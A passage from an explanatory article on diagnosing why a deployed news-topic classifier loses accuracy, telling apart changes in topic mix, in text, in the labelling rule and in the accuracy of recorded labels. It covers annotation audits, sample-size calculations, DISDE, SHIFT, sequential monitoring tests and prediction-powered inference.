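A few hundred new labels can supply each article's topic under both the old labelling rule and the current one, which the news datasets lack. People have to assign these labels by reading the articles afresh, because the recorded labels are also in doubt.

### An audit with two rules

Suppose a site has 10,000 new articles and the classifier disagrees with the recorded label on 2,000 of them. A random sample of 200 articles would contain only about 40 disagreements, too few to divide among several causes, so the auditor adds 100 more articles drawn at random from the disagreements. The random sample is still necessary because it includes articles where the classifier and the record agree, and both can be wrong.

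The extra articles would distort an overall error rate unless the groups were weighted. Suppose annotators find that the record is wrong for 14 of the 140 disagreements and 2 of the 160 agreements. Pooling them gives an error rate of 16/300, or 5.3%. Weighting each group by its share of all the new articles, 20% for disagreements and 80% for agreements, gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues use a more refined version of this idea in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). They collect more human labels where their models are uncertain, reweight the results, and prove that the estimates remain unbiased.

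The annotators read the full article but see neither the prediction nor the recorded label, since people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown. One group applies the old rule and another applies the current one. If the same people applied both, an annotator who had just chosen Politics under one rule might repeat the answer under the other.

For HuffPost in the autumn of 2015, the current rule would be the old one plus the announcement about Donald Trump's campaign. Few sites publish anything so explicit, so elsewhere each group of annotators could learn its rule from examples, such as 50 articles from the relevant period with their recorded sections. But annotators who learn the current rule from recent records will also learn any systematic mistake in them, so the auditor should ask the editors what they intended.

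The audit also needs a control, perhaps 100 old articles that the classifier did not train on, mixed in with the new ones. The old-rule annotators' answers for these show how often people differ from the record when the rule can't have changed. If they differ on 12% of old articles and 13% of new ones, there is little sign that the record has got worse, although 13% alone might look alarming.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

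| Explanation | Answers under the two rules | Recorded label | Classifier, scored by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic mix changed | Agree | As reliable as in the control | Recognises each topic as well as before, but the topics' shares differ |
| The text changed | Agree | As reliable as in the control | Makes more mistakes on kinds of text that have become common |
| The rule changed | Differ for some kinds of story | Follows the current rule | As accurate as before |
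| The record is wrong | Agree | Departs from both rules more often than in the control | As accurate as before |

The last column shows whether the classifier has got worse or the labels have changed. If the classifier is as accurate as before under the old labelling rule, its score fell because the rule changed or because labels are now recorded less accurately. The other columns show which of these happened.

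A headline that omits a necessary fact, such as "Corona Arrives In Texas", would look like changed text in this table, because annotators who read the full article would agree under either rule. The auditor can check for this by showing other annotators only the headline. If they can't tell the topic either, the classifier needs more of the article.

### When annotators disagree

The two groups will label some articles differently even if the rule never changed, because people who apply the same rule also disagree. Having two people apply each rule lets us measure that disagreement. Suppose two people choose different topics for 16% of articles when they apply the same rule, about the rate in Sobhy's test on French news, and for 20% when they apply different rules. If people applying different rules always disagree on the articles affected by the change of rule, the share of affected articles,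 r, satisfies r + (1 − r) × 16% = 20%, so r is about 5%. Without the same-rule comparison, the change would seem to affect 20% of articles.

With 300 articles, the difference between 16% and 20% could easily be due to chance. A rule change is much easier to detect when it concerns one kind of story. If the old-rule annotators put 18 of 20 Trump campaign stories in Politics and the current-rule annotators put 17 of the same 20 in Entertainment, chance is not a plausible explanation.

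For a single article, such as the one about Simone Biles, the conclusion depends on whether the annotators in each pair agree. If both old-rule annotators choose Sports and both current-rule annotators choose U.S. News, the rule changed. If each pair splits between the two topics, both topics probably fit, and neither the prediction nor the record is an error. Dropping these split articles would bias the audit towards easy stories, so it is better to count them separately.

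Asking for two matching answers also protects against careless mistakes. If two annotators each err independently on 8% of articles, both err on 0.64%. The true figure is probably higher, because two people can misread an ambiguous article in the same way.

### Eighty-five labels

In the two-topic example, where the classifier predicts Politics for 69% of new articles, the explanations fit the unlabelled articles equally well but imply different accuracies for each prediction:

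| Share of predictions that are correct | Label shift | Covariate shift | One possible concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Politics | 91% | 82% | 65% |
| Predicted Entertainment | 77% | 89% | 84% |

To compare label shift with covariate shift, take covariate shift as the default explanation and label some of the articles predicted as Politics. Let p₀ be the accuracy under covariate shift, 45/55 or 0.818, and p₁ the accuracy under label shift, 63/69 or 0.913. The test should wrongly reject covariate shift at most 5% of the time, and should reject it 80% of the time if label shift is true. It is one-sided, meaning that only unusually high accuracy counts against covariate shift. On a normal curve, the two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of labels is

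n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

= [(1.645 × 0.386 + 0.842 × 0.282) / 0.095]² ≈ 84.3

which rounds up to 85. The auditor rejects covariate shift if at least 76 of the 85 predictions are correct. A random sample of about 123 new articles would contain 85 with this prediction. Articles predicted as Entertainment would need only 58 labels, because the two accuracies are further apart.

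The auditor should score these predictions by the old rule, so that a change in the rule isn't mistaken for another kind of shift. The calculation also assumes that the explanation is either covariate shift, which implies about 70 correct predictions out of 85, or label shift, which implies about 78. A result of 55, as in the concept shift example, would fit neither.

Labeling mistakes make the test much weaker. If annotators choose the wrong topic for 5% of articles, the apparent accuracies become 87% and 79%. With 85 labels and the same cutoff of 76, the chance of detecting label shift falls from 80% to about 34%. An auditor who knew the 5% error rate could move the cutoff, but would need about 126 labels to restore the 80% chance of detection.

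Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for this kind of planning in medicine, with explicit error rates and a threshold for how large a loss of accuracy matters. They name the shortage of labels after deployment as a main obstacle. For news, collecting 85 careful labels is practical, but a site with 42 sections would need many more to test each section separately.

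### Splitting a loss of accuracy into three parts

An audit that finds several causes at once raises the question of how much each one matters. Cai and colleagues, who divide a loss of accuracy between changes in X and changes in P(Y|X), call their method distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It compares the classifier's errors in the two periods on texts that are common in both. These texts form a shared distribution, S:

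s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A text is rare in S if it is rare in either period. Weighting real articles with a domain classifier approximates S. If the pool holds equal numbers of old and new articles, each article's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the other period. An article that could only have come from one period therefore gets a weight of zero.

Let R_P(x) be the classifier's average loss on text x under the old period's labels, and R_Q(x) its average loss under the new period's labels. The total change in loss is then

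E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The right-hand side has three terms:

- The familiar-text term, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is large if the texts common to both periods are harder than the old period's texts as a whole.
- The labelling term, E_S[R_Q − R_P], is large if the classifier now makes more errors on the same texts.
- The new-text term, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large if the classifier does badly on texts that were rare or absent in the old period.

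For example, suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 15% to 31%, and there are three kinds of story:

| Kind of story | Share of old articles | Share of new articles | Share of S | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 75% | 15% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Celebrities in politics | 25% | 25% | 50% | 24% | 40% |
| New subjects | 0% | 60% | 0% | none | 32% |

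On the shared distribution, the error rate under the old labels is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 24% = 18%. The familiar-text term is the three-point rise from the original 15% to this 18%. Under the new labels, the error rate is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 40% = 26%, so the labelling term is eight points. The new-text term is the remaining five-point rise, from 26% to 31%.

Only the labelling and new-text terms require labels for new articles. The familiar-text term comes from the old labels and the domain classifier.

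The exact split depends on the choice of S. Cai and colleagues also consider making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). In this example, that would raise the labelling term from 8 points to 10, cut the new-text term from 5 to 1.5, and raise the other text term from 3 to 4.5. The labelling term is the largest either way. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice, but they warn that the division between the two text terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

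DISDE was tested on shifts with known causes. A model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census data was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Its inputs deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the labelling term and about two to the other terms combined. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The input X had lacked a relevant fact, as it did with the Corona headline.

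In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied the model to all ages. The new-text term accounted for 17.2 points, and the other terms were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When younger people were merely overrepresented, the new-text term was still larger than the familiar-text term (5.2 points versus 2.0), but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A large new-text term therefore doesn't prove that reweighting will fail.

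Cai and colleagues also used DISDE to explain why DANN, a domain adaptation method, had failed on satellite images. DANN trains a neural network to extract features that look alike in both periods. The terms were 2.8, 0.0 and 4.6 points for ordinary training, and 0.3, 5.3 and 1.5 for DANN. DANN had therefore removed most of the apparent change in the images but made its features less reliable for predicting the label. Something similar could happen if a news classifier learned features that made virus stories look like older stories about Corona beer.

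DISDE works for averages such as accuracy and compares two datasets at a time, which must overlap. Its main weakness for a news audit is that the labelling term cannot distinguish a new rule from bad labels. In the example, errors on stories about celebrities in politics rose from 24% to 40%. The rise would be the same whether editors had moved some of these stories to another section on purpose or new software had filed them there by accident. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the possible causes of a change in P(Y|X).

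The two-rule audit can divide the labelling term further. Suppose the classifier's error rate on these stories is 40% against the record, 36% against the current-rule annotators and 24% against the old-rule annotators. These stories are half of S, so the labelling term is eight points using the record, six using the current-rule answers and zero using the old-rule answers. The new rule therefore accounts for six points and wrong records for two. If part of the term remained under the old rule, the likely cause would be a fact missing from the classifier's input.

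### Finding the affected stories

Overall accuracy can hide a change that affects only a few articles. If HuffPost's 2015 policy had affected 2% of articles, it could have lowered overall accuracy by at most two points, even if every prediction about Trump's campaign was now wrong. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a two-stage framework for finding the groups that such changes affect. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of accuracy worth finding. The first stage tests whether any group at least that large has lost at least that much accuracy through covariate shift, or through a change in P(Y|X). The second stage tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the loss.

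SHIFT searches one part of the data for groups that did badly and tests those groups on the rest, to avoid picking out groups that did badly only by chance. But a variable counts as a possible explanation if the second stage fails to reject it. With a small sample, that stage will therefore fail to reject many variables, and a person has to check them.

Singh and colleagues made one such check in a study of hospital readmissions. A model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency visits, and they found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

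Another study shows the danger of retraining a model for everybody. Singh and colleagues took a model of health insurance coverage trained on data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. Retraining for everybody raised the overall AUC from 69.2% to 73.0% but left one group at 41.8%, no better than guessing. An update limited to the group and variables that SHIFT had identified scored 74.8% overall and 66.4% for that group, though the group's margins of error were wide.

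SHIFT's first stage also works on text. In a dataset of online comments, a classifier for toxic language was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women. SHIFT found a group, making up at least 5% of the comments, in which covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than five points. It found no evidence of a change in P(Y|X). Comments in that group more often discussed politics, race and identity. For groups this small, though, the method needs more labels than a small audit provides. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 examples in the smallest group, which for a group of 5% means at least 2,000 labelled articles.

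SGShift, the method Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) introduce in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, needs fewer labels because it assumes that only a few features have changed their meaning. It keeps the old model and uses the new labels to learn a correction, with a penalty that sets most of the correction's coefficients to zero. On HuffPost headlines from the autumn of 2015, an ideal correction would raise the score for Entertainment when a headline contains "Trump" and change almost nothing else.

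Under Lyu and colleagues' assumptions, the squared error of the correction is at most proportional to a × log(K)/n, where a is the number of features that changed, K is the total number of features and n is the number of new labels. If a and n stay the same, this bound only doubles when the vocabulary grows from a thousand words to a million. They designed SGShift for tables, so a user would first have to turn headlines into columns, such as one per word. SGShift would also flag the word "Trump" if faulty software had put the stories in Entertainment, so users also need the two-rule audit to tell a policy from a mistake.

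### Testing each topic separately

A class-conditional test uses the new labels to check label shift directly. Under label shift, old and new politics articles come from the same distribution, so shuffling their dates should not matter. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, shuffle the dates within each topic many times and measure the difference between the periods each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, P(X|Y) has changed.

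They measure differences by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

The total change therefore equals the change in texts plus the change in labels given the text. It also equals the change in topic mix plus the change in texts within topics, so the sizes of these changes can be compared.

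To test P(Y|X), Maia Polo and colleagues train a model to predict the label, replace the real new labels with random draws from its probabilities, and compare the results. The test's false alarm rate is only approximately right because it depends on the model's quality. A positive result also needs care because a new label mix alone can change P(Y|X), as with the Jim Carrey headline. When the team changed only the mix of star ratings in Amazon food reviews, the tests correctly found no change in P(X|Y) but did find one in P(Y|X).

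### Checking every day without false alarms

An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test on fresh articles every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as the capital of a bettor who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever multiplies by c is at most 1/c, however often the auditor checks.

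The 85-label test can also be run sequentially, as a bet against covariate shift. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.913/0.818 = 1.12 for each correct Politics prediction and by 0.087/0.182 = 0.48 for each wrong one. If covariate shift is true, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If label shift is true, the capital grows and reaches 20 after about 85 articles on average. Rejecting covariate shift when the capital reaches 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but an unlucky run can take much longer than 85 articles.

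*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) applies such bets to whole texts or images instead of predictions with known error rates. The method scores how typical each new example is of its recorded class, then ranks that score among the earlier scores for the same class. If P(X|Y) is stable, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor can expect to profit only if P(X|Y) changes. Vovk calls this change "concept shift". The test can refute label shift, which assumes that P(X|Y) is stable, but it can't show that editors changed their rule.

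Vovk also runs a separate bet on changes in the class mix, and multiplying the two bets' capitals gives the total evidence against an unchanging stream. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the capital reached about 10¹⁰ for the bet on P(X|Y) and exceeded 10¹⁸ for the bet on the class mix. Both had changed, but the evidence was much stronger for the class mix.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to covariate shift. It uses a domain classifier to reweight the earlier examples so that a mild change in the inputs does not set off an alarm. An alarm means either that P(Y|X) has changed or that the inputs have changed too much for the weights to work. A second test monitors only the inputs. *WATCH* diagnoses concept shift if only the main test raises an alarm, and extreme covariate shift if both do.

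This diagnosis is doubtful for news. The text always changes, so the input test would probably have already raised an alarm by the time an editor adopted a new rule, and WATCH would report extreme covariate shift. WATCH is more useful as a signal to start an audit.

On three datasets, WATCH took on average between 116 and 190 examples to detect a change in P(Y|X), while a method that tracks prediction errors directly took between 537 and 803. But tracking errors is better for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that tests like Vovk's do not in general separate the two. In its simulations, only a small fraction of these tests detected a shift soon after deployment that lowered accuracy by more than ten points, and they missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because they need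 enough data from before a shift to establish a baseline.

All these tests also have to wait for labels. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combines delayed error rates with earlier signals, such as the model's uncertainty and changes in the inputs. The early signals may give useful warning of other changes, but not of a pure rule change.

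### Many machine labels and a few human ones

A language model can label all 10,000 new articles, but its mistakes would bias any rate calculated from its labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove this bias. The method's confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is, and they get narrower as the model gets better.

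Suppose we want to estimate the classifier's error rate under the current rule. The language model disagrees with the classifier on 24% of the articles without human labels. On 200 other articles, chosen at random, the language model disagrees with the classifier on 50 (25%), and people disagree with the classifier on 36 (18%). The language model's rate is seven points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 24% − 7% = 17%.

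If 32 of the 36 errors that people found are also among the model's 50, the estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the human labels alone. This is the precision that about 270 human labels would give. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which a number λ sets how much the machine labels count:

estimate = λ × (average machine verdict on articles without human labels) + average of (human verdict − λ × machine verdict) on articles with them

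With λ = 0 the estimate is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is the calculation above. With λ = 0.6, it is 0.6 × 24% + (18% − 0.6 × 25%) = 17.4%, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points, about the same as 375 human labels alone would give. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the intervals from the original method, which uses λ = 1, wider than those from human labels alone. It chooses λ automatically to prevent this.

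The correction applies to the average over all articles, so it doesn't make any single machine label more trustworthy. It may also be wrong for a particular kind of story. If the model is mostly wrong about campaign stories but right about travel, the overall correction will be wrong for both. The human and machine labels should also be based on the same rule, or the machine labels will add little.

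Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this method with sequential testing. Each round needs only a few human labels, and the limit on false alarms holds without assumptions about the machine labels. But their alarm depends on the average error since monitoring began, which can be slow to change. If the error rate is 15% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 31%, the running average takes another 23 weeks to reach 20%. A news site would do better to restart the average regularly.

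### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Each diagnosis supports a different action:

| Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|
| The topic mix changed | Estimate the new mix and correct the classifier's probabilities |
| Familiar but difficult texts became more common | Reweight the old articles |
| New kinds of text arrived | Label some of them and retrain |
| The classifier's input lacks a relevant fact | Add it, for example by using the full article |
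| The rule changed | Relabel the affected old articles under the new rule and retrain |
| The record is wrong | Correct the record and leave the classifier alone |

Correcting for a new topic mix takes little work, but it can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose a site publishes an article without checking its section if the classifier is at least 90% sure. In the two-topic example, the classifier is 82% sure of its Politics predictions, so people check them all. Correcting for label shift raises that confidence to 91%, so the site publishes 6,900 of 10,000 articles unchecked. About 600 of these are in the wrong section under label shift, and about 1,250 under covariate shift.

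Reweighting old articles after a labelling rule changes gives outdated labels more influence. In August 2015, the old headlines most similar to HuffPost's new campaign stories were earlier headlines about Trump, many of them presumably labelled Politics. Training a classifier with importance weights would therefore have reinforced the abandoned rule.

Mistaking bad records for a new rule is harder to notice, because measured accuracy improves. Suppose there are two topics and faulty software reverses the labels for 5% of articles, all of a recognisable kind. The old classifier gives the true topic for 90% of these articles. If retraining makes it match the recorded labels for 90% of them, its measured accuracy rises by four percentage points, while its true accuracy falls by the same amount.

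The auditor can also make the opposite mistake, treating a new labeling rule as a series of errors and changing the labels back. A classifier that suggests sections to editors would then keep suggesting sections they had stopped using. Corrected labels should therefore go in a new column beside the originals, with the date and the rule that the annotators applied. Otherwise, if editors reversed a decision, as HuffPost's did in December 2015, someone would have to recreate the old labels.
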